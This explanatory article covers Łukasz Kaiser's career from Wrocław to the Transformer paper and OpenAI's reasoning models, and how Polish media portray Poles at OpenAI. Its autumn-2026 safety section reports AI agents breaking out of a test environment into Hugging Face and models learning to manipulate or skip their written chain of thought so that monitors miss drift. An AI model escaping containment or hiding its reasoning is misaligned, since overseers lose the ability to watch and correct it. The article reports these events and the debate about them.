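# Łukasz Kaiser's public profile in Poland and his Polish-language interviews on AI

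## Kaiser's career from Wrocław to OpenAI

Łukasz Kaiser is a Polish computer scientist who works on deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. With seven others, he co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design that most large language models use. The T in ChatGPT stands for Transformer. He later moved to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and worked there on reasoning models, which go through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI calls him a co-inventor of both the Transformer and reasoning models in the biography it published with *Learning Powerful Models*, his English-language talk to the OpenAI Forum, which went online in October 2025.

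Kaiser's career took place almost entirely outside Poland. He studied for his master's degrees in Wrocław, then earned his doctorate in Germany, held a permanent research post in France and did his best-known work for two American companies. Polish interest in him stems from his origins, his studies in Wrocław and his later backing of a startup founded by Poles.

### Wrocław, Aachen and Paris

According to OpenAI's biography, Kaiser earned an MSc from the University of Wrocław and a PhD from RWTH Aachen University in 2008, and held a tenured position at University Paris Diderot, where he worked on logic and automata theory. Most of the other details come from *Łukasz Kaiser*, an entry in the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki. This source is weaker because its account of his later business ties conflicts with the company's own pages, so the dates that follow deserve some caution.

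According to the entry, Kaiser finished a master's in mathematics at Wrocław in 2001 and another in computer science in 2004. His Aachen dissertation, *Logic and Games on Automatic Structures*, won the 2009 E.W. Beth Dissertation Prize, an award for outstanding theses in logic, language and information. He stayed in Aachen as a postdoctoral researcher, then moved to a laboratory at Paris Diderot, and in late 2010 became a *chargé de recherche*, a permanent researcher employed by the French national research organisation CNRS.

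The "automatic structures" in the dissertation's title are mathematical objects, some of them infinite, that automata can describe exactly. An automaton here is an imaginary machine with a finite number of states. It reads a string of symbols one at a time, and each symbol moves it from one state to another. An automaton can check the addition of two whole numbers of any length, for example, because it works digit by digit and only has to keep track of the carry. The title also refers to games, which logicians often use to determine whether a statement is true. One player defends the statement and another attacks it, and the statement is true if the defender can always win.

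Automata theorists study how much memory a machine needs and how many steps it takes, and Kaiser still explains neural networks in those terms.

He left Paris in 2013 for Google Brain, Google's deep learning group in California. IQ.wiki dates the move to August, but Kaiser remembers it as towards the end of the year. In the Forum talk he said that a researcher could ignore automata theory for a few years and return to the same problems, whereas in AI something new seems to happen every week.

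### What the Transformer changed

At Google, Kaiser co-authored TensorFlow, a software system for building and training neural networks. Machine translation was a major problem at the time, and researchers favoured recurrent neural networks for it. In a 2014 paper, Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, used such a network to translate sentences from one language to another. Kaiser recalled that some researchers then thought recurrent networks might be the last kind of model anyone would need.

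A recurrent network reads text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers and combines that list with a second one, the state, which it carries over from the earlier tokens. From these it computes a new state and a set of probabilities for the next token. The state stays the same size however long the text is. Kaiser pictured the network as a snail that crawls along a line of words with a fixed quantity of numbers in its tummy.

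To translate "The mug fell off the shelf but it did not break" into Polish, a translator has to know what "it" refers to, because a Polish verb in the past tense shows gender. A mug is masculine and takes *stłukł*, while a shelf is feminine and takes *stłukła*. By the time a recurrent network reaches "it", five other words have changed its state since "mug", and the network can use only what the state still holds about the mug. This is manageable over eleven words, but over a long page, details from the beginning tend to fade.

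A Transformer has no such state. It compares each word directly with all the others, so "mug" and "shelf" are each one step away from "it". In this operation, called attention, the network weighs how much each part of the text matters to every other part, and it learns from data how to set the weights.

For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value in the 2017 paper. To score how much "mug" matters to "it", the network multiplies the query of "it" by the key of "mug", entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then divides by the square root of the length of the list (64 in the paper, so the divisor is 8), which keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function then converts the scores for all eleven words into positive weights that add up to 1. The network multiplies each of the eleven value lists by its word's weight and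 adds the results to get the new representation of "it". If "mug" has a weight of 0.7, most of that representation comes from "mug". The paper writes this as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values of all the words and d is the length of a key.

This takes more computation. Going from eleven words to twenty-two raises the number of pairs from 121 to 484, whereas a recurrent network would go from eleven steps to twenty-two. Kaiser sees the difference as an advantage. A recurrent network uses constant memory and does work proportional to the text's length, n, while a Transformer's memory grows with n and its work with n², which makes it the more powerful machine by an automata theorist's measure. In his analogy, the Transformer is the second snail, which carries every word it meets on its shell and can look back at all of them.

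The other, practical gain was that chips can process a whole text at once in training, because no position has to wait for a state from the position before. When a Transformer generates text, it still produces one word at a time, drawing only on the words already there. The larger of the paper's models trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia processors and beat the best existing systems at translating English into German and into French. The team also tested the Transformer on parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar, for which far less training data exists. It beat recurrent networks by a wide margin, and Kaiser likes to cite that result because it suggested that the Transformer needed fewer examples to learn from.

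In the talk, he also described attention as the Transformer's big new invention, which slightly overstates its novelty. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014. The 2017 team removed the recurrence and kept the attention, and many specialists doubted at the time that this would work.

### One of eight

The other seven authors are Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer, Niki Parmar, Jakob Uszkoreit, Llion Jones, Aidan Gomez and Illia Polosukhin. According to a note in the paper, all eight contributed equally and their names are in random order, so Kaiser's place near the end of the list does not indicate a smaller contribution. Uszkoreit had the hunch that attention could work without recurrence. According to the same note, Kaiser and Gomez worked together on Tensor2Tensor, a software library that replaced the team's earlier code, improved the results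 and sped up the research. IQ.wiki reports that this library contained the first public version of the Transformer's code, which helped other laboratories adopt the design quickly.

Kaiser's documented contribution lies more in building and testing the Transformer than in first proposing it, though eight people worked on it closely together for months, so the distinction is not sharp. "Co-inventor" is accurate, but it would be wrong to call him or any of the others the sole inventor. "Attention Is All You Need" has more than 150,000 citations, and all eight authors have left Google.

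### OpenAI and the reasoning models

According to IQ.wiki, Kaiser joined OpenAI in April 2021. He worked on GPT-4 and on Codex, a model that writes computer code. Language models of that period got nearly all their abilities from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Given "The mug fell off the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then compares these probabilities with the actual next word and uses gradient descent to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, slightly in the direction that would have made that word more likely. Repeating this on text from much of the internet teaches the model grammar, many facts and some ability to solve problems.

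The usual way to get a better model was to build a bigger one and train it on more text. Kaiser told the Forum that results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems at about sixth-grade level (Tom has eight balls and sells three; how many are left?), made him and his colleagues doubt how far this would go. At some point between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, they found that the models got around 35% of the problems right. Scores rose with size, but when the researchers extended the curve, reaching 60% seemed to require a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The internet did not hold enough text to train a model that large.

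Reasoning models got around this. Kaiser calls them deceptively simple, since they are usually the same Transformers underneath. But before answering, the model may write some text for itself, which researchers call the chain of thought. For the problem about Tom's balls, it might write that Tom starts with eight, that selling means subtracting, and that eight minus three is five. On harder problems, these intermediate steps help a great deal.

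Training a model to write good chains of thought takes a different method. Gradient descent needs a small change in the model's numbers to produce a small change in the error. A chain of thought prevents this, because the model picks one definite word at every step. OpenAI therefore used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model attempts a problem many times and a program checks the final answers, so nobody has to write out the correct reasoning in advance. Training then strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that came out right.

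However, somebody has to supply the correct answer or a program that can recognise one, so the method suits mathematics and programming much more obviously than essay writing. Kaiser pointed out with some pleasure that, because training no longer depends on the smooth path, the model can use outside tools such as web search in the middle of its work.

Kaiser had used reinforcement learning before, in research on Atari video games that he published in 2019 while at Google. At OpenAI, the work led to o1, the company's first released reasoning model, which it announced in September 2024, and then to o3. OpenAI's biography describes him as a co-inventor of reasoning models, and its credits for o1 list him among several leaders of the project. *Who We Are*, the team page of Pathway, a startup in which he invested, calls him the "main researcher" behind o1. OpenAI does not make that claim, and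 its wording is more reliable because it knows who did what, whereas Pathway has an obvious interest in its investor's stature.

### Pathway, and where he works now

Pathway is also Kaiser's clearest current link to Polish technology. The company began in 2020, and its home page, *The Post-Transformer era starts here*, lists Zuzanna Stamirowska, Jan Chorowski and Adrian Kosowski as founders and Kaiser as an adviser. Kaiser was the firm's first backer, investing his own money as a business angel. He already knew Chorowski's work, having co-written a paper with him and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. In August 2026 Pathway (2026) announced a valuation of $500 million and a formal advisory group, in which Kaiser advises on the research and development roadmap.

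Kaiser, one of the Transformer's inventors, has invested in Pathway, whose main project is a network design meant to succeed the Transformer. Even this Polish connection is mostly based outside Poland. Stamirowska told the Polish business outlet XYZ, in its English-language article *Pathway wants to rewrite the economics of AI*, that the founders set up the company in the United States in 2024 and moved there.

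Whether Kaiser still works at OpenAI is unclear. The last firm evidence that he did is OpenAI's page for the Forum talk, from October 2025, which lists him as a deep learning researcher at the company. The episode notes for *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, an English-language interview with him on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, describe him as a former researcher at both Google Brain and OpenAI. Pathway wrote in its announcement that he "has been a researcher" at the two companies, which could be true whether or not he has left OpenAI. The XYZ article puts his time at OpenAI in the past tense but also quotes an investor who refers to "Łukasz Kaiser of OpenAI".

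The podcast notes probably deserve the most weight because they accompany a long conversation with Kaiser and use the word "former", though they are a producer's summary. None of these later descriptions is a statement by Kaiser or OpenAI that he has left, and none gives a departure date. He has probably left OpenAI since October 2025, but his current affiliation is unclear.

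## How Polish media present Kaiser and the other Poles at OpenAI

Polish media tend to treat Kaiser and the other researchers from Poland who have worked at OpenAI as a group. His research record is as strong as anyone's in the group, but he gets much less news coverage than Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders.

### Who belongs to the group

Reports on the Poles at OpenAI differ in whom they name. In Science in Poland's *Polish computer scientist announced as Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, a report on Pachocki's 2024 promotion, the Polish Press Agency mentioned three other Poles in high positions: Zaremba, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Mądry. It left out Kaiser, who had worked at OpenAI for about three years by then. A claim about o1, which OpenAI announced that September, included Kaiser along with Pachocki, Zaremba, Sidor and Jerry Tworek.

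By October 2026 the daily Rzeczpospolita was reporting that "Polish" OpenAI had begun to crumble. Under that subheading in *OpenAI wyrzuca Polaka dbającego o bezpieczeństwo. Chodzi o bunt agentów AI* (2026), Michał Duszczyk named Pachocki, Zaremba, Tworek and the safety researcher Tomek Korbak among "our compatriots" at the company. He also included Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's former head of robotics and consumer hardware, without explaining her connection to Poland. The label is used so loosely that the absence of a name may mean very little.

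Pachocki studied computer science at the University of Warsaw, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and joined OpenAI in 2017. He led the development of GPT-4 and has run the company's research as chief scientist since May 2024.

Zaremba co-founded OpenAI in 2015. The University of Warsaw, where he studied mathematics and computer science, credits him with leading the team that developed ChatGPT. In March 2026 he became OpenAI's head of AI resilience.

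Sidor is a research scientist who worked on GPT-4 and has degrees from Cambridge and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2024, Mądry, an MIT professor, headed OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the Polish Press Agency described as responsible for AI safety. Tworek worked on GPT-4, ChatGPT and OpenAI's first coding models, and later ran its reasoning models team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

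Kaiser's career differs somewhat from theirs. He did his most famous work, on the Transformer, at Google, and he was neither a founder nor chief scientist at OpenAI. Reporters usually write about a company when someone there gets a senior job, loses one or issues a warning. Kaiser has seldom made news in these ways, which probably explains much of the difference in attention.

### Five of the seven leaders of o1

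Marcin Piątkowski, a Polish economist, wrote on X that five of the seven leading researchers on o1 were Polish, and that this might be one of Poland's biggest contributions ever to global science and progress. He attached a screenshot of OpenAI's leadership list as evidence. Modrzejewski reported the post in *5 out of 7 leading OpenAI researchers working on new AI models*, on the website British Poles, and named the five as Pachocki, Kaiser, Sidor, Tworek and Zaremba.

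The count is correct. OpenAI's credits for o1 list seven leaders of the reasoning research, and the other two are Liam Fedus and Mark Chen. The names are in alphabetical order by first name, so Kaiser's place in the middle has no significance. Only Tworek has the word "overall" after his name, which presumably means that he led the whole effort.

Besides these seven leaders, OpenAI credits 21 foundational contributors, 47 core contributors and 93 other contributors to the reasoning research, 168 people in all. The five Poles were 71% of the leadership but only about 3% of the researchers. The 3% is a minimum, because some of the 161 other contributors may also be Polish. OpenAI doesn't give nationalities, and surnames are poor evidence of them. The Polish share of the leadership also depends on which leaders are counted. OpenAI names eight executive leaders for o1, and Pachocki is the only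 one of the five Poles among them.

Modrzejewski called the people on the leadership chart "the most important developers", which goes further than OpenAI does. The people who lead a project are not always the ones who had its main ideas. In a September 2025 blog post titled *Jakub and Szymon*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credits Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, with a share in the first ideas behind reasoning models. Yet the o1 credits list Sutskever as a foundational contributor, not a leader.

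Piątkowski's larger point about a Polish contribution to science is harder to support. OpenAI is an American company, and in the same credits it thanks Microsoft for the infrastructure it trained its models on. Poland supplied people and part of their education. At least three of the five studied at Polish universities, Pachocki and Zaremba in Warsaw and Kaiser in Wrocław. But Pachocki and Kaiser earned their doctorates abroad, and Sidor earned his degrees in Britain and the United States.

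So the list is decent evidence that Poland has produced some excellent AI researchers, but not that Polish laboratories are strong. If anything, it suggests a problem for those laboratories, since all five researchers went abroad to do this work. TVP World, the Polish public broadcaster's English-language channel, has described the same path, noting that Pachocki and Mati Staniszewski, co-founder of the voice AI company ElevenLabs, both studied in Poland before building their careers elsewhere.

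The list is also out of date, since at most four of the five are still at OpenAI, and more likely three. Tworek resigned in January 2026, explaining that his research plans did not fit OpenAI's current priorities (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years*). He has since founded a startup, Core Automation, to build systems that learn continuously and need less data. Kaiser has probably left as well, though neither he nor OpenAI has confirmed it. Pachocki and Zaremba still held senior posts in October 2026, and there is no sign that Sidor has left.

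### Warsaw, Kluczbork and Altman's praise

Altman visited the University of Warsaw on 23 May 2023, on a world tour to meet people who used or built on OpenAI's products. Zaremba and Sidor joined him on stage. IDEAS NCBR (2023), the Polish research centre that organised the conversation, introduced Sidor as a co-creator of ChatGPT. Kaiser was not among the speakers, although he worked at OpenAI and had contributed to GPT-4.

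According to Warsaw Business Journal's *Sam Altman talks about AI opportunities for Poland at Warsaw University* (2023), Altman spent a significant amount of time talking about Poland and its people. He said he did not know what the country did to create such engineering and research talent, a remark that became the headline of The Recursive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The visitors also met the Polish prime minister. For a Polish audience that had only recently discovered ChatGPT, the two men sitting next to Altman were the Poles who had helped to make it. OpenAI's reasons for sending those two are not on record, so Kaiser's absence is weak evidence of how the company ranked him.

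Pachocki's promotion a year later gave Polish outlets a simpler story, about a University of Warsaw graduate who took over from Sutskever as head of research at the world's best-known AI company. The Polish Press Agency reported that Altman had called him "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation". The website Do It in Poland went further and treated the appointment as a national success. The full headline of its article *Jakub Pachocki Appointed Chief Scientist at OpenAI* (2024) called the news a celebration of Polish talent and international recognition. Kaiser was not involved, and the Press Agency's list of other Poles at OpenAI did not include him.

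Zaremba's best-documented appearance in Poland was on 1 August 2025 in Kluczbork, his hometown, where he talked about uses of AI at work and in everyday life. People came from all over the country and filled the town's sports hall. The Polish title of the 85-minute recording describes him as the creator of ChatGPT. According to the transcript page *Wojciech Zaremba* (2025), the questions he took included whether AI had quietly become equal to human intelligence. The University of Warsaw published its own account, in which the rector hoped to welcome Zaremba back to the university soon. That account does not mention Kaiser, and nothing suggests that he was in Kluczbork.

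Polish hosts and reporters have called several people the "creator of ChatGPT" or something similar, which is a generous title for any one person. The university called Zaremba "co-founder of OpenAI and ChatGPT", and Sidor was presented as a co-creator at the 2023 event. Kaiser has at least as good a claim as a co-inventor of the Transformer, although that design is several steps removed from ChatGPT and came from another company.

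Altman's blog post, a tribute to Pachocki and Sidor, appeared the following month. He wrote that OpenAI would not be OpenAI without them and complained that they had not received enough public credit. He recalled that when most researchers thought reinforcement learning would stop improving as it grew, the two scaled it up to find out where it broke, which led to OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota. He also credited them with leading the pre-training of GPT-4 and building much of the infrastructure behind the company's other discoveries.

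Altman appears to mention Kaiser only once, writing that Pachocki and Sidor, "together with Ilya and Lukasz", drove the initial ideas that led to the reasoning breakthrough. He gave no surnames, but "Lukasz" is almost certainly Kaiser, the only person in the o1 credits whose first name is spelled that way.

Altman's phrase is better evidence of what Kaiser did than his place on the leadership list. The list shows only that he held a leading role, whereas Altman put him among four people who had the first ideas, when the project could most easily have failed. Altman was in a position to know, though he was writing a tribute from memory and did not say which ideas came from whom. This is the strongest praise of Kaiser's work at OpenAI, but it names him only once, in passing, in a post titled after two of his colleagues and written to praise them.

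### The turn to safety in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Polish coverage shifted from what the Poles at OpenAI had built to what they feared. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, and three days later Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind", on the company's website.

Researchers monitor reasoning models partly by reading their chains of thought. According to Duszczyk's summary of the essay in Rzeczpospolita's *Polak z OpenAI bije na alarm* (2026) ("A Pole from OpenAI sounds the alarm"), Pachocki warned that the newest models were learning to manipulate this written reasoning or to do without it. Researchers could then miss when a model begins to drift from what its makers intended. Pachocki wanted the leading laboratories, including OpenAI, to freeze or at least greatly slow their work on new generations of models, and called for mandatory international safety thresholds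 enforced by outsiders.

In November he made a more specific proposal, that the companies voluntarily agree on measurable limits to AI development until they had better ways to monitor and control their models, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Polish scientist at OpenAI proposes limit to development of AI* (2026). One possible yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so such a limit would presumably stop companies from training models that fell below an agreed number. Pachocki did not name a number or a timetable, but he warned that AI could start to speed up its own development as early as 2027. Altman backed the proposal.

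Korbak's dismissal came between the two. Agents built by OpenAI had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was the main technical contact between OpenAI and METR. OpenAI then fired him and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

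OpenAI first said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later spoke of a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak replied that talking to METR had been his job. He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor how its agents think. OpenAI denies retaliating against anyone for raising concerns, and the public record does not show which account is correct.

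When three researchers were fired from OpenAI, some Polish outlets focused their headlines on one of them, a Pole. Rzeczpospolita reported in its headline that OpenAI had thrown out "a Pole", and Petryszyn (2026) used a similar headline for the gaming site gram.pl, *Zwolniony z OpenAI Polak ostrzega* ("A Pole fired from OpenAI warns"). Other outlets did not single him out. Geekweek Interia's *Wielki spór w OpenAI* (2026) ("Great dispute at OpenAI") mentioned all three researchers in its headline. In November, Money.pl again emphasised nationality with *"Nikt nie jest przygotowany". Polak wrócił do OpenAI i ostrzega* (2026) ("'Nobody is prepared'. A Pole has returned to OpenAI and warns"), which covered both Pachocki's essay and Mądry's response to it in its opening.

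None of this coverage appears to quote Kaiser. His opinion would be useful because he helped lead the research that gave rise to the written reasoning Pachocki and Korbak worry about losing. There is no indication that any of these reporters asked him for it, and his silence doesn't show whether he agrees with Pachocki and Korbak.

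## What Kaiser says about AI progress, education and Poland

Kaiser has given several long interviews since 2025, but no interview with him in Polish has been confirmed. One may well exist in a newspaper or in recordings from a Polish machine-learning conference. For now, the best guide to his views is what he has said in English, mostly to American hosts who had little reason to ask about Poland.

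### His talks and interviews

Kaiser's only confirmed talk at a Polish institution was at his old university, the University of Wrocław. *We like deep learning and we like to listen about it*, the programme of a seminar for students there, lists an "OpenAI invited talk" by Kaiser on 20 March, but does not give the year, subject or language. The year was probably 2023, because the weekly seminar skipped 10 April and 1 May, which were both Mondays and public holidays that year. If so, Kaiser spoke six days after OpenAI released GPT-4, which he had worked on.

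The University of Wrocław also reported, in a news item apparently from October 2024, that its graduate Kaiser had received an award from NEC C&C, a Japanese foundation.

Pachocki is much easier to hear in Polish than Kaiser. His 40-minute interview on the channel This is IT, *Wewnętrzny monolog naszych maszyn! Moja droga* (2025) ("The inner monologue of our machines! My path"), drew more than 124,000 views. He talked about o1, reinforcement learning and models that train better models. Kaiser could have discussed all of these topics just as well.

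Kaiser spoke in English to the OpenAI Forum in October 2025 and to the MAD Podcast in November. AI Podcast's *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google*, which has an English outline, followed in December 2025, and the Unsupervised Learning interview in June 2026. His arguments are clearest in the Forum talk because OpenAI published a transcript. The producers' notes to the June interview summarise his views without quoting him.

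### Learning from less data

Kaiser told the Forum that he judges progress in AI by whether machines can learn from less data. He had recently gone to Berkeley to hear a robotics professor who likes to ask, on a slide, where our self-driving cars are. Kaiser wanted to laugh, because he had taken one to the metro in San Francisco. Then he realised that the car could not have driven him over the bridge to Berkeley, whereas a person with that much practice in San Francisco could drive anywhere in California.

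The bridge is an imperfect test because a driverless car's range also depends on permits and its operator's caution. Science is a better example. A model learning competitive programming can practise on 100,000 past problems, but a mathematician may have only three or four papers about the object she is studying, so a system that needs that many examples won't help her much.

Kaiser says that learning from less data takes a computationally more powerful model, one that can use more memory and do more work on the same input. He borrowed Sutskever's picture of two circles, one for powerful models and one for models that researchers can train well. Some researchers used to think that the circles did not overlap, and there were theorems that a very powerful model would either memorise its examples or be almost impossible to train. Kaiser says the field has advanced by making more and more powerful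 models trainable, first recurrent networks, then Transformers and then reasoning models.

A reasoning model is powerful because it can write as much as it needs before it answers. With a question of 100 words, a Transformer has about 10,000 pairs of words to compare. If it first writes 9,900 words of reasoning, it has about 100 million pairs. Adding layers to the network does much less to reduce the amount of data it needs. Kaiser recalled that an early paper on scaling suggested bigger models might need fewer examples, but researchers later corrected this. The training data has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

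His main evidence is how models score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. It has fifteen questions with whole-number answers, which a program can easily check. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning, scored about 13%, or two questions. An early version of o1 scored 56% and o1 itself 83%, and by October 2025 the newest models scored above 90%. GPT-4o had trained on almost the whole internet, while o1's additional training used a fairly small collection of mathematics and coding problems.

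This shows that the new training worked, but it is weaker evidence about how much data it needs. OpenAI built its reasoning models on pre-trained ones, so they had also learned from internet data. They also attempted the same problems many times, which replaces some of the data with computing power. The comparison with human learners has a similar weakness. Yijia Dai, a student at Cornell University, likened pre-training to evolution in a question to Kaiser. If that is right, a child also starts with what evolution has provided, and counting only what the child sees in one lifetime overstates how efficiently people learn.

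Kaiser illustrates the point about data with the example of a zoo. An older model could tell a visitor when the San Francisco zoo opens only if it had memorised the hours, which might have changed since. A reasoning model can learn from a few examples to look up the hours, and can then do the same for any zoo in the world.

He acknowledged a weakness in his theory. Computer scientists can state exactly how much memory and computation a model uses, but they have no comparably good theory of what makes a model learnable. Researchers found the learnable ones by trying many tricks. Kaiser compared this to building planes by flapping things in the air, without a theory of aerodynamics. His two circles therefore organize the past decade sensibly but are little help in predicting which powerful model will be trainable next.

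In Kaiser's account, a Transformer can start its training from random numbers, but a reasoning model has to start from a pre-trained model that already has some ability to reason. He said on the MAD Podcast that pre-training still helps, but that reasoning models now give larger gains for the same spending. His claim that pre-training still helps has held up. Pachocki's idea of a limit based on perplexity, which Warsaw Business Journal reported in November 2026, would make little sense if better pre-training no longer made models more capable.

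### Jokes, cups and the next architecture

In October 2025, Kaiser saw reinforcement learning's need for checkable answers as the biggest obstacle. He asked the Forum to imagine ChatGPT going to a bar. To hold a conversation there, it would have to remember what an old friend likes, take in what a stranger said an hour ago and find something to say that suits both. If it told a joke, no program could mark the joke as correct.

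AI companies have a partial solution, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and training favours the kind they prefer. But people rate replies more slowly than a program does, and a model can learn to please them without being right. Kaiser and Chorowski discussed the method at a San Francisco meetup in April 2024, according to Pathway's *The Future of Large Language Models by Lukasz Kaiser and Jan Chorowski* (2024).

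Kaiser expects the boundary between pre-training and reinforcement learning to become adjustable, so that researchers can set it wherever it works best. They can't yet move it very far because so little pre-training text contains an answer to check.

He thought this also held models back in science. A colleague had given a reasoning model a mathematics paper and asked it to improve the main result, and after 17 minutes it did. Kaiser called such improvements "little things". He argued that for big advances, scientists often rely on intuition and on metaphors from the physical world, such as his snails.

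That line between little and big things is already out of date in mathematics, where models went well beyond small improvements in 2026. This is consistent with his explanation, because he would expect models to advance fastest in subjects where a program can check the work, as it can in mathematics. A professor at the Forum asked him about Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Kaiser said that models had probably trained on very little Lean, but that he hoped for good results within a few months.

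In June 2026 Kaiser was still worried about tasks without checkable answers, which took up more than nine minutes of his interview with Unsupervised Learning. Other parts covered the physical world and multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. According to the interview's outline, these models are still missing something. The producers describe him as impressed by how far the current approach has come but unsure whether Transformers can generalise to cases unlike their training data as well as people do.

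In October, when a listener asked about bottlenecks in the design of reasoning models, Kaiser doubted that the solution lay in the Transformer itself. He thought it mattered more how a model learns its chains of thought and how training assigns credit to the steps that helped. In June he and his host discussed what might come after Transformers. That may be a change of emphasis, or the host may simply have raised the question.

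In between, Kaiser was due to take part in a mock boxing match about the Transformer in San Francisco. Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* announced the event for 5 May 2026, with a "clapometer" to choose the winner. It put Kosowski and Mathias Lechner, of the startup Liquid AI, on the post-Transformer side. Kaiser, billed as the Transformer's co-inventor, was evidently meant to defend it against Pathway, which he had backed with his own money. The organisers called the event tongue-in-cheek, so the side he took is weak evidence of what he believes.

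The serious argument against the Transformer is that it has no state to carry along, which Kaiser counts among its strengths. If someone hides a ball under one of three cups and then swaps the cups fifty times, a recurrent network can update the ball's position after each swap. A Transformer must work out the position from the whole list of swaps. A reasoning model can write down the position after every swap, so in Kaiser's terms the extra writing makes up for the missing state.

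Critics find this clumsy. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites Google DeepMind research that found a chain of thought to be more like leafing through old notes than having a memory that can be updated. On this view, long contexts don't give a model stable memory either. Kaiser had told the Forum that long contexts take a lot of memory and computation, so he and the critics agree on part of the problem. Huxiu published the article after Noam Shazeer, one of Kaiser's seven co-authors on the Transformer paper, left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI. OpenAI evidently thinks that changing the design can still bring improvements.

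### A tenfold gain from coding agents

According to the June notes, Kaiser uses Codex every day and estimates that his own research productivity has risen tenfold. Codex is now an agent that can carry out a programming task by itself over many steps. His estimate is high, because a researcher who spends half the day writing code and half reading and thinking could at most double his output, even if writing the code took no time. For a tenfold gain, the agents would have to take over at least nine tenths of the work. That is conceivable for someone who spends most of the day setting up experiments, and Kaiser may have been thinking of how many experiments he can run, which is easier to increase than the number of discoveries.

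In September 2026, OpenAI published figures showing that its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, that would make about four times the work in total, less than half the tenfold gain Kaiser estimates for himself. The two numbers measure different things, since OpenAI counted the agents' work and Kaiser was judging his own results. He is also an enthusiast whose field suits these tools unusually well, so his estimate may be honest and still tell us little about what other researchers can expect.

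### Education, universities and Polish research

Kaiser has made no known statement on schools, or on whether young people should still learn mathematics and programming now that models can do much of both. The question relates to his own experience, since he trained as a logician and leaves much of his coding to an agent. At the Forum he talked a good deal about school mathematics and competitions, but only as tests for models.

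Speaking about his own education, Kaiser said he had wanted to build a brain with computers since he was very young, but wrote his doctorate in logic because doctorates in neural networks were unpopular when he was a student. He also advised researchers who are stuck to step back and go for a walk, which is hard to do when the field moves so fast. Neither remark is good evidence of his views on how universities should teach.

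Kaiser said more about universities as places of research, and he was optimistic about them. Academic labs had found large-scale pre-training very hard, but research on reasoning can start with a model that somebody else has already trained, and OpenAI and others had released some openly. Software for at least part of the reinforcement learning was also available. Because the field had been public for only about a year, Kaiser expected discoveries from many places besides OpenAI.

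In another of his examples, a reasoning model spent 23 minutes on one problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In reinforcement learning, sixteen attempts of that length would take more than six hours of computing for a single problem. A university can test ideas on easier problems and smaller models, but the example suggests it may not find out whether they still work at the size the companies use.

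Kaiser did not mention Poland in the talk, though his reasoning would apply to a laboratory in Wrocław as much as to one in Boston. Wrocław has interested students. In October 2024 the university reported that nearly 200 people had attended its first conference on AI, and its students regularly do well in contests to program game-playing AI. Research grants there are small by the standards of AI companies. Paweł Gawrychowski, a computer scientist at the institute, won 2.23 million złoty for a project on algorithms that process huge strings of data. That is a good sum for theoretical work, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of training large models.

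Kaiser is also not known to have said whether Poland can keep or attract AI researchers. Pathway is a discouraging example, because its founders were the kind of people a country would want to keep, and they chose America. *Spółka polskich naukowców wyceniona na 500 mln USD* ("Company of Polish scientists valued at $500 million"; Głowacka, 2026), an article in the business daily Puls Biznesu, reports that they hope to make language models cheaper and more efficient, which is close to the sort of research Kaiser thinks is open to more than a few big laboratories. One startup can't settle the question, since a company also needs investors and customers, which a university laboratory can do without.

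### Risk and regulation

Kaiser has no known public position on how dangerous AI is, who should oversee it or whether governments should regulate it. OpenAI, however, summarised his Forum talk as "deeply values-aligned" and credited him with emphasising safety and wanting the benefits of AI to reach everyone instead of a few actors. The transcript barely supports this summary, which is better evidence of how OpenAI wanted to present the talk than of what Kaiser thinks about risk. He used the word "safe" only about self-driving cars, and his closest remark about sharing the benefits was that academic laboratories could now take part.

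The Unsupervised Learning outline has fourteen chapters, none of them on safety or regulation. The December interview may have touched on these subjects. According to AI Podcast's outline, Kaiser was asked whether AI is moving too fast and discussed it for a little over two minutes, with an analogy about cars. He also explained why he dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most tasks), and near the end he answered AI's sceptics. The outline doesn't include what he said, and a worry about speed could be about jobs or quality as easily as catastrophe.
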